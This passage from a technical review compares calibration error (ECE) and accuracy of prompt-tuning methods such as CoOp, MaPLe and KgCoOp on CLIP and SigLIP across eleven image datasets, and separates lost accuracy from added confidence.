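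Learning more parameters doesn't necessarily increase calibration error. In these experiments, CoOp learns only 16 vectors, or 8,192 numbers. Wang and colleagues (2024) also tested FLYP, which retrains all the weights of both encoders. Its average ECE on novel classes was 13.27, slightly below CoOp's 13.84.

The location of the learned vectors seems to matter more. Visual prompt tuning (VPT) puts them in the image encoder and leaves the text side unchanged. Wang and colleagues (2025) tested VPT on four datasets (Flowers102, StanfordCars, DTD and UCF101). Its ECE on novel classes averaged 6.99 across the four, compared with 5.66 for zero-shot CLIP and 19.06 for CoOp.

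### CoCoOp, MaPLe and CoPrompt

CoCoOp, MaPLe and CoPrompt have a slightly higher average ECE on novel classes than zero-shot CLIP in every study that includes them. The increase for CoCoOp is 1.9 points in the 2024 study, 1.5 in the 2025 study and 0.9 in the 2026 measurements. For MaPLe it is 1.3, 0.9 and 1.3 points, in the same order. Only one of these sources includes CoPrompt, and the increase there is 1.4 points.

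The average increase in ECE comes from large increases on a few datasets. In the 2024 results, CoCoOp has a higher ECE than zero-shot CLIP on five of the eleven datasets and MaPLe on four, and each has a lower ECE on the rest. Someone using MaPLe on a new task is therefore more likely to see no increase than an increase of exactly 1.3 points.

It is also unclear which version of MaPLe the studies tested. Both papers by Wang and colleagues, and later *M-PFT*, report a "prompt depth" of zero instead of the standard nine layers. The zero may be a misprint or may reflect how the code counts layers. If the studies did switch off the deeper prompts, their results are for a weaker form of tuning than the published method.

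On base classes, MaPLe is better calibrated than zero-shot CLIP in both studies by Wang and colleagues. CoPrompt is also better calibrated than zero-shot CLIP in the 2025 study, the only one that includes it. CoCoOp is about as well calibrated as zero-shot CLIP. The 2024 paper describes CoOp as the best calibrated learner on base classes, but MaPLe's average of 2.76 is slightly lower than CoOp's 2.95.

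### KgCoOp and the error on base classes

KgCoOp's results contradict the claim that tuning generally harms calibration on novel classes. Its average ECE on these classes is slightly lower than zero-shot CLIP's in all three measurements (4.36 vs. 4.43, 4.48 vs. 4.61, and 3.71 vs. 4.43). Only the last difference is larger than reruns might produce, so the safest conclusion is that KgCoOp is no worse calibrated than zero-shot CLIP.

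KgCoOp's weakness is its calibration on base classes. Its ECE there is between 5.8 and 6.0 over eleven datasets, compared with 3.58 for zero-shot CLIP, and varies little between studies. Wang and colleagues (2025) show reliability diagrams for StanfordCars in which KgCoOp's accuracy on base classes exceeds its confidence. Tuning improved accuracy on these classes, but KgCoOp's penalty kept the model's confidence near the zero-shot level.

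ProGrad behaves much like KgCoOp, with an ECE of 5.76 on base classes and 4.22 on novel classes in the 2024 study. TCP and PromptKD show a milder version of the same pattern. These learners all use a teacher or a penalty to limit what tuning can change. PromptSRC does too, but its ECE stays close to that of zero-shot CLIP, at 3.76 on base classes and 3.84 on novel classes.

Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the choice between learners as a trade-off in which better calibration on one half of the classes means worse calibration on the other. Comparing different learners is weak evidence for this, because they differ in many ways at once. The same paper includes a better test, which adds KgCoOp's penalty to other learners without changing anything else.

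| Learner | Base ECE | Novel ECE | Base ECE with penalty | Novel ECE with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 3.07 | 14.49 | 5.82 | 4.48 |
| MaPLe | 2.75 | 5.46 | 4.01 | 4.29 |
| CoPrompt | 2.60 | 5.96 | 4.01 | 4.99 |

In each case, the penalty lowers error on novel classes and raises it on base classes. The exchange is clearly worthwhile for CoOp, whose error falls by ten points on novel classes and rises by fewer than three on base classes. For MaPLe and CoPrompt, the two changes are nearly equal in size. Performance on the two sets of classes does not always trade off, though. DePT does badly on both, and PromptSRC does reasonably well on both.

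### Overconfident or underconfident?

ECE measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, not its direction, so the averages alone can't confirm that a learner is overconfident on novel classes or underconfident on base ones. Direct evidence of the direction exists for five learners, and for most of them it comes from a single dataset.

| Learner | Evidence | Base classes | Novel classes |
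|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | reliability diagrams, StanfordCars; signed bins, DTD | about right | overconfident |
| KgCoOp | reliability diagrams, StanfordCars | underconfident | about right |
| MaPLe | signed bins, DTD | – | overconfident |
| ProGrad | signed bins, DTD | – | slightly overconfident |
| ProDA | description of ImageNet results | underconfident | – |

Wang and colleagues (2024) also plot the signed gap for each class for CoOp, CoCoOp, KgCoOp, MaPLe and ProGrad. These plots show which novel classes the models are overconfident on, but they don't give a signed average for each learner. The two 2026 papers include reliability diagrams that show underconfidence on base classes and overconfidence on novel ones, and they present this pattern as typical of prompt tuning.

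Temperature scaling experiments provide indirect evidence. The method multiplies all of a model's logits by one number fitted on labelled images, so it either raises confidence on every image or lowers it on every image. Wang and colleagues (2025) tested LeVine and colleagues' version, which fits the number on ImageNet. They report that it reduced overconfidence on novel classes but worsened underconfidence on base classes, so it must have lowered the models' confidence on both.

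| Learner | Base ECE before | Base ECE after | Novel ECE before | Novel ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 3.07 | 8.25 | 14.58 | 7.96 |
| CoCoOp | 3.60 | 9.12 | 6.14 | 4.81 |
| MaPLe | 2.75 | 6.68 | 5.46 | 4.05 |
| KgCoOp | 5.82 | 8.49 | 4.48 | 3.36 |
| PromptSRC | 3.75 | 6.74 | 4.15 | 3.48 |

Lowering confidence improved calibration on novel classes for all five learners, which suggests that all five were overconfident there on balance, even though the total error of KgCoOp and PromptSRC is no larger than that of zero-shot CLIP. The base-class columns are less informative because lowering confidence raises ECE whether a model is underconfident or perfectly calibrated.

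In a 2024 experiment, Wang and colleagues fitted the number on base-class images and then applied it to novel classes. ECE on novel classes rose for six of their seven learners, including KgCoOp (from 4.36 to 8.49) and ProGrad (from 4.22 to 10.25). According to them, the models were underconfident on base classes, so the fitted number raised confidence everywhere, including on novel classes that didn't need it. Only CoOp's ECE on novel classes fell, from 13.84 to 12.95, which fits a model whose confidence on base classes was already about right or slightly too high.

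ECE is essentially the only evidence for DePT, TCP, CoPrompt, PromptKD, HiCroPL and MMRL. DePT is very probably overconfident on novel classes, given how closely its results follow CoOp's. Whether the other five are overconfident or underconfident is unknown.

### Where the measurements disagree

CoOp's ECE on base classes is about 3 in both studies by Wang and colleagues but 6.35 in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*. The average in *M-PFT*, which excludes ImageNet, is 6.82. More than half of the difference comes from FGVCAircraft, where ECE is 5.56 in Wang and colleagues' results and 25.70 in the other two papers. The two sets of results agree closely on several other datasets, such as Caltech101 and OxfordPets.

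The 2026 paper treats this error as underconfidence, which is hard to believe for FGVCAircraft. CoOp's accuracy on the base classes there is 35 per cent, so if the whole error were underconfidence, its mean confidence would be below 10 per cent, far lower than zero-shot CLIP's on the same images. Mean confidence of around 60 per cent is much more plausible, and would mean that this CoOp model had overfitted its training images so badly that it was overconfident even on new photographs of the base classes.

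The training settings may have contributed. The 2024 study used a learning rate of 0.002 and batches of 32 images for CoOp, whereas the 2026 paper gives a learning rate of 0.005 and batches of 8. With the same number of passes through the data, the second set of settings produces four times as many updates, at 2.5 times the learning rate. But the 2026 paper also reports using each learner's official implementation, so it isn't clear which settings applied to CoOp. *M-PFT* also gives both sets of settings. The settings don't explain why most of the extra error falls on one dataset, or why CoOp's error on novel classes is slightly lower than in the 2024 study.

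The 2026 results for CoOp appear to mix different models. Temperature scaling can't change which class a model predicts, so it can't change accuracy, but the paper reports an average base-class accuracy of 81.0 per cent without it and 83.1 per cent with it. The two rows must come from separately tuned models, and the one without scaling may be an unusually poor run. The paper's supplement also lists an average adaptive calibration error of 14.09 for CoOp on novel classes, compared with an ECE of 12.63 on the same ten datasets, although the two metrics differ by less than 0.1 in the 2024 averages. The supplement's values are closer to the 2024 results than to those in the paper itself. Until someone repeats the experiment, an ECE of about 3 is the better supported figure for CoOp on base classes.

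The disagreement over ProDA is more serious because it affects whether the learner has a calibration problem on novel classes at all. Its ECE on these classes is 4.27 in the 2024 study, or 4.54 without ImageNet, but 9.03 in the 2026 measurement over the same ten datasets. Increases on EuroSAT, SUN397, FGVCAircraft and DTD account for the whole difference. On base classes, ProDA's ECE is lower in the 2026 measurement, falling from 5.14 to 4.02.

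Stronger tuning could produce both changes by raising confidence on all classes, which would correct underconfidence on base classes and add overconfidence on novel ones. The 2024 study used a learning rate of 0.001 for ProDA, a fifth of the rate in the 2026 paper. However, between the same two studies, error on novel classes changed by less than 0.1 points for ProGrad and only about 0.5 points for PromptSRC. Settling the question would require running ProDA at both learning rates with everything else fixed. Until then, neither 4.27 nor 9.03 is safe to quote alone.

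### The newest learners and SigLIP

HiCroPL and MMRL, both from 2025, are the most accurate learners in *M-PFT*, and on CLIP they don't show the problem on average. Their ECEs on novel classes are 3.69 and 3.72, about a point lower than zero-shot CLIP's 4.65. MMRL's ECE on novel classes has a standard deviation between runs of about 0.5 points on a typical dataset, and averaging over ten datasets should reduce it, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. On base classes, MMRL is also better calibrated than zero-shot CLIP, while HiCroPL is level with it. Both results come from one paper.

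The average calibration error on novel classes over all nine learners in *M-PFT* is 5.98, but CoOp and ProDA account for the excess over zero-shot CLIP. The other seven average 4.59, slightly less than zero-shot CLIP, so the overall average does not show that tuning in general still worsens calibration on novel classes. DePT's results show that newer methods can also worsen it.

*M-PFT* repeats its measurements on SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP that was pre-trained by scoring each image–text pair separately instead of comparing it with the rest of the batch. The last two columns show how much tuning changes each model's ECE on novel classes.

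| Learner | SigLIP base ECE | SigLIP novel ECE | Novel change, SigLIP | Novel change, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 4.64 | 3.22 | – | – |
| CoOp | 2.54 | 6.94 | +3.72 | +7.98 |
| CoCoOp | 2.51 | 5.57 | +2.35 | +0.90 |
| MaPLe | 2.56 | 4.66 | +1.44 | +1.53 |
| KgCoOp | 3.33 | 3.48 | +0.26 | −0.75 |
| ProDA | 4.20 | 4.63 | +1.41 | +4.38 |
| ProGrad | 4.12 | 3.42 | +0.20 | −0.13 |
| PromptSRC | 2.11 | 3.58 | +0.36 | −0.08 |
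| HiCroPL | 1.82 | 2.77 | −0.45 | −0.96 |
| MMRL | 1.60 | 3.73 | +0.51 | −0.93 |

CoOp again has the highest calibration error on novel classes, although its error grows by less than half as much as on CLIP. HiCroPL is the only one of the nine learners with a lower ECE than untuned SigLIP. The other eight have a higher ECE, but the increase is half a point or less for KgCoOp, ProGrad, PromptSRC and MMRL.

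On SigLIP's base classes, all nine learners are better calibrated than the untuned model. This includes KgCoOp and ProGrad, whose calibration errors on CLIP's base classes are well above the zero-shot level. Holding a tuned model close to its starting point, as these two learners do, therefore does not always increase calibration error on base classes.

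## Separating lost accuracy from excess confidence

A tuned model's signed gap on novel classes can grow because its confidence rises, its accuracy falls, or both. Suppose zero-shot CLIP gets 74 per cent of a set of images right with a mean confidence of 74 per cent. One prompt learner raises mean confidence to 88 per cent without changing accuracy. Another lowers accuracy to 60 per cent without changing mean confidence. Both have a signed gap of +14 percentage points, but the second gets 14 more images in every hundred wrong than the first.

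With C for mean confidence and A for accuracy, the signed gap is C − A, and its growth from the zero-shot to the tuned model is

growth = (C_tuned − C_zero-shot) + (A_zero-shot − A_tuned)

The first bracket is added confidence and the second is lost accuracy. Papers rarely publish mean confidence, but accuracy and ECE together limit its possible values. For CoOp, the figures in Wang and colleagues (2025) imply that lost accuracy accounts for at least about two thirds of the growth in overconfidence.

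### The accuracy gap

Each cell in this table gives accuracy on base classes, then on novel classes, in per cent. The averages cover all eleven datasets, except the one marked with a dagger, which leaves out ImageNet.

| Model | Zhou and colleagues (2022) | Yao and colleagues (2023) | Wang and colleagues (2025) | *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
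| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.34 / 74.22 | 69.34 / 74.22 | 69.49 / 74.32 | 69.50 / 74.30 |
| CoOp | 82.69 / 63.22 | 82.63 / 67.99 | 82.97 / 61.74 | 81.00 / 68.32 |
| CoCoOp | 80.47 / 71.69 | 80.47 / 71.69 | 80.57 / 72.47 | – |
| KgCoOp | – | 80.73 / 73.6 | 82.29 / 72.21 | 81.18 / 73.67 |
| MaPLe | – | – | 82.11 / 73.89 | 82.41† / 75.17 |

All four learners raise accuracy on base classes by at least 11 points. On novel classes, CoOp loses between 6 and 13 points, while the other three stay within about 2.5 points of zero-shot CLIP. In the CoCoOp paper, Zhou and colleagues found that CoOp was less accurate than zero-shot CLIP on the novel classes of all eleven datasets, by 0.3 points on ImageNet and up to 21.5 on UCF101, while CoCoOp was more accurate than zero-shot CLIP on four of them.

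A tuned model's accuracy on each half of the classes should be compared with zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on the same half, because the two halves are not equally hard. Zero-shot CLIP scores about five points higher on the novel half. CoOp's drop of 19.5 points from base to novel classes in the CoCoOp paper therefore mixes the effect of tuning with a difference in difficulty that makes the drop smaller.

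According to Zhou and colleagues, CLIP's developers tuned the zero-shot baseline's hand-written prompt for each dataset using all the classes, including the half later treated as novel. CoOp learned its prompt from only the base classes, so some of the accuracy gap may reflect the baseline's advantage, although nobody seems to have measured how much.

CoOp's novel accuracy also varies between papers far more than its base accuracy does. Yao and colleagues give two values, 63.22 in their discussion and 67.99 in their results table. Prompt length can't explain this difference, because the 2022 and 2023 papers both used four vectors initialized with "a photo of a". Whatever the reason, CoOp's accuracy loss depends on the training run, so the accuracy and ECE used in a calculation should come from the same paper.

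### How much of CoOp's gap is lost accuracy

The calculation uses the fact that the size of the signed gap can't exceed ECE (see the section on measuring the error). Mean confidence therefore lies within one ECE of accuracy. This also holds for averages over datasets, because it holds for each dataset. The last column below is calculated from the figures published by Wang and colleagues (2025).

| Model and classes | Accuracy | ECE | Possible mean confidence |
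|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP, novel | 74.32 | 4.61 | 69.7 to 78.9 |
| CoOp, novel | 61.74 | 14.58 | 47.2 to 76.3 |
| Zero-shot CLIP, base | 69.49 | 3.58 | 65.9 to 73.1 |
| CoOp, base | 82.97 | 3.07 | 79.9 to 86.0 |
| KgCoOp, base | 82.29 | 5.82 | 76.5 to 88.1 |

On novel classes, CoOp's mean confidence is at most 76.3 per cent and zero-shot CLIP's is at least 69.7 per cent, so tuning raised confidence by at most 6.6 points. Accuracy fell by 12.6 points. The signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) therefore grew by at most 19.2 points, and lost accuracy accounts for at least about 66 per cent of that growth.

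Confidence may not have risen at all. If nearly all of CoOp's ECE is overconfidence, as the bins for DTD suggest, its mean confidence is close to the upper limit of 76.3. Zero-shot CLIP's mean confidence could be anywhere from 69.7 to 78.9, so the change could be anything from a fall of 2.6 points to a rise of 6.6.

For any pair of models, the minimum share of lost accuracy is

(A_zero-shot − A_tuned) / (ECE_tuned + ECE_zero-shot)

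provided that accuracy fell and the signed gap grew. A minimum of this kind is cautious, because it assumes that zero-shot CLIP was underconfident by its full ECE and that the tuned model is overconfident by its full ECE.

The result for CoOp depends on the assumption that the accuracies and the ECE values come from the same training runs. Wang and colleagues report them in separate tables, both as averages over eleven datasets, and don't say explicitly that the runs match. A small mismatch wouldn't change the conclusion, because the minimum would drop to one half only if CoOp's accuracy in the runs behind the ECE values reached 64.7 per cent, three points higher than reported. But other papers report even higher accuracies, so the assumption matters.

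By the same arithmetic, CoOp's mean confidence on base classes is at least 79.9 per cent and zero-shot CLIP's is at most 73.1, so tuning raised confidence by at least 6.8 points. Accuracy rose by 13.5 points and ended up close to confidence. Tuning therefore raised confidence more on base classes than on novel classes, where accuracy fell and confidence rose by at most 6.6 points.

CoOp is at least 3.6 points less confident on novel classes than on base classes, but its accuracy is 21 points lower. This suggests that, contrary to the usual description of the problem, tuning barely raised CLIP's confidence on novel classes and may have lowered it. Tuning also made the model 12.6 points less accurate on those classes, so its confidence had to fall by the same amount to stay calibrated. It did not fall nearly that far, which left it much too high for the model's accuracy.

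The split is arithmetic and doesn't identify a cause. A single change in the text features could both make wrong classes score highest and widen the top class's lead. Still, in these results, explaining only the higher confidence leaves out most of the growth in overconfidence.

### Less lopsided results

The two 2026 papers report smaller accuracy losses for CoOp, so their figures allow a larger role for confidence.

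| Source | Accuracy lost | Largest possible growth of the gap | Minimum share of lost accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2025) | 12.58 | 19.19 | 66% |
| *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* | 5.98 | 16.88 | 35% |
| *M-PFT* | 5.67 | 17.28 | 33% |

If nearly all of CoOp's calibration error is overconfidence, lost accuracy accounts for between about a third and three quarters of the growth in that error in both 2026 papers, and mean confidence rose by at least 2 points. The two papers count as one measurement because they seem to share most of their CoOp results. Some of their ECE values may also come from the 2024 runs, so it is less certain that their accuracy and ECE figures describe the same runs.

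Tuning can also widen the gap between confidence and accuracy mostly by raising confidence. Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several learners on pathMNIST, a dataset of microscope images of tissue. On the novel classes, zero-shot CLIP's accuracy was 44.7 per cent and CoOp's was 31.6, while ECE was 15.27 for zero-shot CLIP and 61.28 for CoOp. If nearly all of CoOp's calibration error is overconfidence, its mean confidence was about 93 per cent, some 33 to 63 points above zero-shot CLIP's. The 13-point loss of accuracy then explains less than a third of the 46-point rise in ECE.

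On the base classes of pathMNIST, CoOp had an accuracy of 92.5 per cent and an ECE of 1.56, so its mean confidence was between 91 and 94 per cent. Its mean confidence was apparently about the same on tissue types not seen in tuning, where its accuracy was below one third.

### Claims that accuracy held up

Wang and colleagues (2025) say CoOp is overconfident because tuning raises its confidence on all classes, which matches its improved accuracy on base classes but not its "nearly unchanged accuracy on new classes". However, their table shows that CoOp's accuracy on new classes falls by 12.6 points, and elsewhere they acknowledge that most prompt learners are less accurate than zero-shot CLIP on new classes.

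The phrase appears again in the paper's appendix, where it describes CoCoOp, MaPLe, PromptSRC and CoPrompt. It is fair there, because the three of these methods listed in the accuracy table score within two points of zero-shot CLIP.

They support the explanation with a plot that shows higher confidence after tuning on UCF101. That rise can occur alongside a large loss of accuracy. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* reports that, on the novel classes of UCF101, CoOp has an accuracy of 62.83 per cent and an ECE of 18.74, while zero-shot CLIP has an accuracy of 78.60 per cent and an ECE of 5.52. By the formula above, lost accuracy makes up at least 65 per cent of the growth on that dataset too.

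KgCoOp's mean confidence on base classes is at least 76.5 per cent, compared with at most 73.1 per cent for zero-shot CLIP, a rise of at least 3.4 points. Its penalty slowed the growth of confidence but did not stop it, so Wang and colleagues' claim that the penalty preserves zero-shot CLIP's confidence level needs qualifying. KgCoOp remains underconfident on these classes because its accuracy rose more, by 12.8 points.

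The 2026 papers go further and describe novel accuracy as improved. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* introduces its results by saying that models such as CoOp and MaPLe "offer improved accuracy over zero-shot CLIP". This is wrong for CoOp, whose average is 6 points lower. CoOp gains less than a point on Caltech101 and EuroSAT and loses accuracy on every other dataset. MaPLe's average is 0.9 points higher, but this includes a 12-point gain on EuroSAT, and without that dataset its average would be slightly below zero-shot CLIP's.

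The zero-shot row of the paper's table contains an error. It lists 72.40 per cent for the novel classes of ImageNet, the same as for the base classes, but the row's stated average of 74.30 requires a value of about 68.1, which agrees with the 68.14 in the CoCoOp paper.

*M-PFT* also reports that prompt tuning improves on zero-shot accuracy but degrades calibration for methods such as CoOp and ProDA. Over its ten datasets, zero-shot CLIP scores 74.92 per cent on novel classes and the nine tuned models average 74.09. Four of the nine score higher than zero-shot CLIP and five score lower. CoOp and ProDA, the paper's examples of poor calibration, have the lowest accuracy. On SigLIP, only three of the nine tuned models beat the untuned model's 81.67 per cent, and the average is 80.07.

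These statements misleadingly make the problem look like one of confidence alone. Correcting CoOp's confidence still leaves it worse than zero-shot CLIP.

### Calibration can differ at the same accuracy

Lost accuracy doesn't explain every difference in calibration. The next table shows accuracy and ECE for every learner for which one of two papers reports both. It lists accuracy on base classes, then on novel classes, and ECE on novel classes only. The averages from *M-PFT* leave out ImageNet.

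| Model | Accuracy, Wang and colleagues (2025) | Novel ECE | Accuracy, *M-PFT* | Novel ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.49 / 74.32 | 4.61 | 69.21 / 74.92 | 4.65 |
| CoOp | 82.97 / 61.74 | 14.58 | 81.54 / 69.25 | 12.63 |
| DePT | 83.70 / 65.04 | 14.58 | – | – |
| ProDA | – | – | 78.24 / 70.22 | 9.03 |
| KgCoOp | 82.29 / 72.21 | 4.48 | 81.72 / 74.07 | 3.90 |
| CoCoOp | 80.57 / 72.47 | 6.14 | 80.57 / 73.44 | 5.55 |
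| CoPrompt | 82.32 / 73.29 | 5.96 | – | – |
| ProGrad | – | – | 76.61 / 74.03 | 4.52 |
| MaPLe | 82.11 / 73.89 | 5.46 | 82.41 / 75.64 | 6.18 |
| PromptSRC | – | – | 84.72 / 75.80 | 4.57 |
| MMRL | – | – | 86.37 / 76.88 | 3.72 |
| HiCroPL | – | – | 86.20 / 77.52 | 3.69 |
| PromptKD | 85.74 / 79.80 | 4.38 | – | – |

The three learners with the highest ECE, CoOp, DePT and ProDA, also lost the most accuracy. Among the others, accuracy predicts ECE poorly. KgCoOp and CoCoOp differ by only 0.3 points in novel accuracy in the 2025 results, but their ECEs are 4.48 and 6.14. This ECE gap is well above the differences between reruns of the same code, and *M-PFT* finds one of the same size. PromptKD is 7.6 points more accurate than KgCoOp, but its ECE is only 0.1 points lower.

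In *M-PFT*, MaPLe looks like the clearest case of worse calibration without lost accuracy, since its average accuracy is above zero-shot CLIP's and its ECE is 1.5 points higher. But averages can hide offsetting changes. The earlier 2026 paper reports that MaPLe lost 4.7 points of accuracy on Flowers102, where its ECE rose from 4.91 to 11.67, while its large accuracy gain came from EuroSAT. Comparisons between learners are therefore only suggestive and can't show that accuracy and calibration are separate.

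Rescaling confidence separates excess confidence from lost accuracy because it leaves every prediction, and therefore accuracy, unchanged. Wang and colleagues (2024) used a separate multiplier for each predicted class and cut CoOp's average expected calibration error (ECE) on novel classes from 13.84 to 7.00.

Lowering a model's confidence can improve its calibration even if tuning only made the model less accurate and never raised its confidence. The success of a rescaling correction is therefore no evidence about whether the gap came from lost accuracy or increased confidence.

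Some fixes applied during training also change accuracy. Wang and colleagues (2025) added a penalty called Dynamic Outlier Regularization (DOR) to CoOp's training. ECE on novel classes fell from 14.58 to 6.49, about as low as with rescaling, but accuracy also rose from 61.74 to 72.01 per cent. This 10-point gain is larger than the fall in ECE, so DOR could have produced the whole improvement without lowering average confidence. Rescaling and DOR look almost equally good by ECE alone, but DOR is the better choice for a user who needs correct answers.

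A model can also become more overconfident while its confidence falls. *M-PFT* reports an experiment in which MaPLe was trained with an extra loss term that pushes the text features of different classes apart. Accuracy on novel classes fell from 75.64 to 72.06 per cent and ECE rose from 6.18 to 6.80, which the paper attributes to amplified overconfidence. But accuracy fell by 3.6 points while ECE rose by only 0.6, so if MaPLe's calibration error is mostly overconfidence, its mean confidence fell by about 3 points.

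### What to report

The accuracy and mean confidence in a complete report are enough to separate lost accuracy from excess confidence, provided that both figures for the tuned model come from the same runs. Papers should give both figures for each dataset, because a gain on EuroSAT can cancel a loss on Flowers102 in an average. A paper that proposes a correction should give the same figures before and after applying it.

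A tester who has the predictions can also sort the images by which model classified them correctly. Here is an invented example with 100 novel images.

| Which model is right | Images | Zero-shot mean confidence | Tuned mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 56 | 80% | 85% |
| Zero-shot CLIP only | 18 | 65% | 65% |
| Tuned model only | 6 | 60% | 65% |
| Neither | 20 | 65% | 65% |

Accuracy falls from 74 to 62 per cent and mean confidence rises from 73.1 to 76.2. The signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) therefore grows by 15.1 points, from −0.9 to +14.2, with 12 points due to lost accuracy and 3.1 to added confidence. Nearly all the added confidence is on images that both models get right, where it does little harm. The damage comes from the images in the second row, where the tuned model replaced 18 right answers with wrong ones and was just as confident in them. Rescaling could lower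 the 65 per cent confidence in that row, but recovering the 18 answers would require a better prompt.

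## Variation across datasets, shot counts and image encoders

CoOp's calibration error on novel classes ranges from less than 2 points on pet breeds to more than 28 on aircraft models, so its average of about 13 describes few datasets well. The error is smallest on datasets that zero-shot CLIP classifies almost perfectly and largest where CLIP is often wrong. Error on novel classes also appears to grow with the number of shots and to change with the image encoder, but there is less evidence for both.

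### Novel-class error on each dataset

The table gives the ECE that Wang and colleagues measured on novel classes in 2024, sorted by CoOp's error.

| Dataset | Zero-shot CLIP | CoOp | CoCoOp | MaPLe | KgCoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OxfordPets | 3.42 | 1.83 | 2.19 | 2.51 | 3.16 |
| Food101 | 1.83 | 3.83 | 1.70 | 1.26 | 1.98 |
| Caltech101 | 1.60 | 4.08 | 3.89 | 1.33 | 1.96 |
| ImageNet | 2.09 | 10.69 | 1.65 | 2.39 | 1.80 |
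| StanfordCars | 3.31 | 12.50 | 2.31 | 2.02 | 2.81 |
| EuroSAT | 9.12 | 12.71 | 12.32 | 9.06 | 6.82 |
| SUN397 | 3.48 | 13.70 | 2.20 | 3.01 | 1.28 |
| Flowers102 | 4.91 | 18.34 | 11.49 | 13.43 | 5.99 |
| UCF101 | 5.52 | 19.24 | 4.48 | 2.38 | 2.64 |
| DTD | 6.86 | 26.86 | 15.71 | 15.71 | 7.03 |
| FGVCAircraft | 6.55 | 28.44 | 11.26 | 10.38 | 12.53 |

CoOp's ECE exceeds 10 on eight of the eleven datasets. CoCoOp and MaPLe are poorly calibrated mainly on Flowers102, DTD and FGVCAircraft. Over the other eight datasets, ECE averages 3.84 for CoCoOp and 3.00 for MaPLe, compared with 3.80 for zero-shot CLIP. Choosing the three worst datasets after seeing the results exaggerates the contrast, but *M-PFT* (2026) also reports high ECE for MaPLe on all three, with 11.67 on Flowers102, 12.16 on DTD and 11.61 on FGVCAircraft. It reports 11.68 on EuroSAT, where the 2024 study found no increase over zero-shot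 CLIP.

On average, KgCoOp is calibrated at least as well as zero-shot CLIP, but its calibration error on FGVCAircraft is nearly twice CLIP's. ProGrad and PromptSRC, which like KgCoOp stay close to CLIP's original behaviour, are also poorly calibrated on this dataset, with ECEs of 13.18 and 9.79.

*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* reports an ECE of 6.06 for KgCoOp on the novel classes of FGVCAircraft, while the other 2026 paper reports 12.53. This gap explains most of the difference between the two studies' averages for KgCoOp. The lower figure may be a copying error, because the paper lists the same accuracy, 36.77 per cent, for KgCoOp on the base and novel halves of FGVCAircraft, and the same base-class ECE, 3.27, on FGVCAircraft and OxfordPets. The weakness on this dataset is probably real, since ProGrad and PromptSRC are worse calibrated than zero-shot CLIP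 on novel aircraft in both sets of measurements.

The studies agree more on which datasets give CoOp a high ECE than on the ECE values. On FGVCAircraft, its ECE is 28.44 in the 2024 study and 30.44 in the 2026 papers, but the 2026 values are lower on DTD (20.82, against 26.86 in 2024) and Flowers102 (12.13, against 18.34). Wang and colleagues (2025) report an average of 19.06 over Flowers102, StanfordCars, DTD and UCF101. The same four datasets average 19.24 in the 2024 results and 15.86 in the 2026 results.

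The ranking of datasets also depends partly on the tuning method. Like CoOp, FLYP, which retrains all of CLIP's weights, has its highest ECE on FGVCAircraft (36.52) and its lowest on OxfordPets (0.73). But its ECE is less than half of CoOp's on DTD and EuroSAT, and considerably higher than CoOp's on StanfordCars and SUN397.

### Underconfidence on OxfordPets

CoOp probably has a lower ECE than zero-shot CLIP on OxfordPets because zero-shot CLIP is underconfident there, and tuning raises confidence closer to accuracy.

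Zero-shot CLIP is underconfident on the novel pet images, because its ECE of 3.42 is larger than overconfidence alone could produce. Confidence can't exceed 100 per cent, so in any bin it can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. Overconfident bins can therefore contribute no more to ECE than the model's overall error rate, which is 2.9 per cent on these images. At least 0.5 points must come from underconfident bins, and the true amount is probably much larger, because overconfidence could contribute the full 2.9 points only if the model were fully confident in every wrong answer.

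The same argument applies to six of the nine tuned models in *M-PFT*. KgCoOp, CoCoOp, MaPLe, ProGrad, PromptSRC and HiCroPL each have an ECE above their error rate on novel pets (3.42 against 2.33 per cent for KgCoOp), so they are underconfident on at least some of those images. The usual description of tuned models as overconfident on novel classes doesn't fit this dataset.

### What predicts CoOp's error

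A user with a new dataset may want to know in advance whether it will behave like OxfordPets or like FGVCAircraft. One way to look for a predictor is to rank the eleven datasets by some property and by CoOp's ECE, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings. This rank correlation is 1 if the orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The correlations here use the 2024 ECE values and the zero-shot accuracies in the 2026 papers, with ImageNet's novel accuracy corrected to 68.1 per cent.

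| Property of the dataset | Rank correlation with CoOp's novel ECE |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot accuracy on base classes | −0.81 |
| Zero-shot accuracy on novel classes | −0.70 |
| Zero-shot ECE on novel classes | +0.75 |
| Number of novel test images | −0.40 |
| Number of novel classes | +0.02 |

Zero-shot accuracy on the base classes is the most useful of these, because a tester can measure it without labelled images of novel classes. CLIP classifies more than 90 per cent of base images correctly on Caltech101, OxfordPets and Food101, the three datasets where CoOp's error on novel classes is below 5. It classifies 53 per cent correctly on DTD and 28 per cent on FGVCAircraft, where CoOp's error is highest.

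Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because a model with 97 per cent accuracy can be overconfident by at most 3 points, while one with 25 per cent accuracy can be overconfident by up to 75. The next table shows CoOp's ECE on novel classes divided by its error rate, using accuracy and ECE from *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*.

| Dataset | Zero-shot accuracy, base (%) | CoOp's accuracy, novel (%) | CoOp's ECE, novel | ECE divided by error rate |
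|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 97.2 | 94.2 | 2.16 | 0.37 |
| OxfordPets | 91.3 | 96.5 | 1.67 | 0.48 |
| Food101 | 90.1 | 90.6 | 3.03 | 0.32 |
| ImageNet | 72.4 | 59.1 | 10.69 | 0.26 |
| Flowers102 | 71.8 | 69.9 | 12.13 | 0.40 |
| UCF101 | 71.0 | 62.8 | 18.74 | 0.50 |
| SUN397 | 69.4 | 70.8 | 13.70 | 0.47 |
| StanfordCars | 63.6 | 65.3 | 11.73 | 0.34 |
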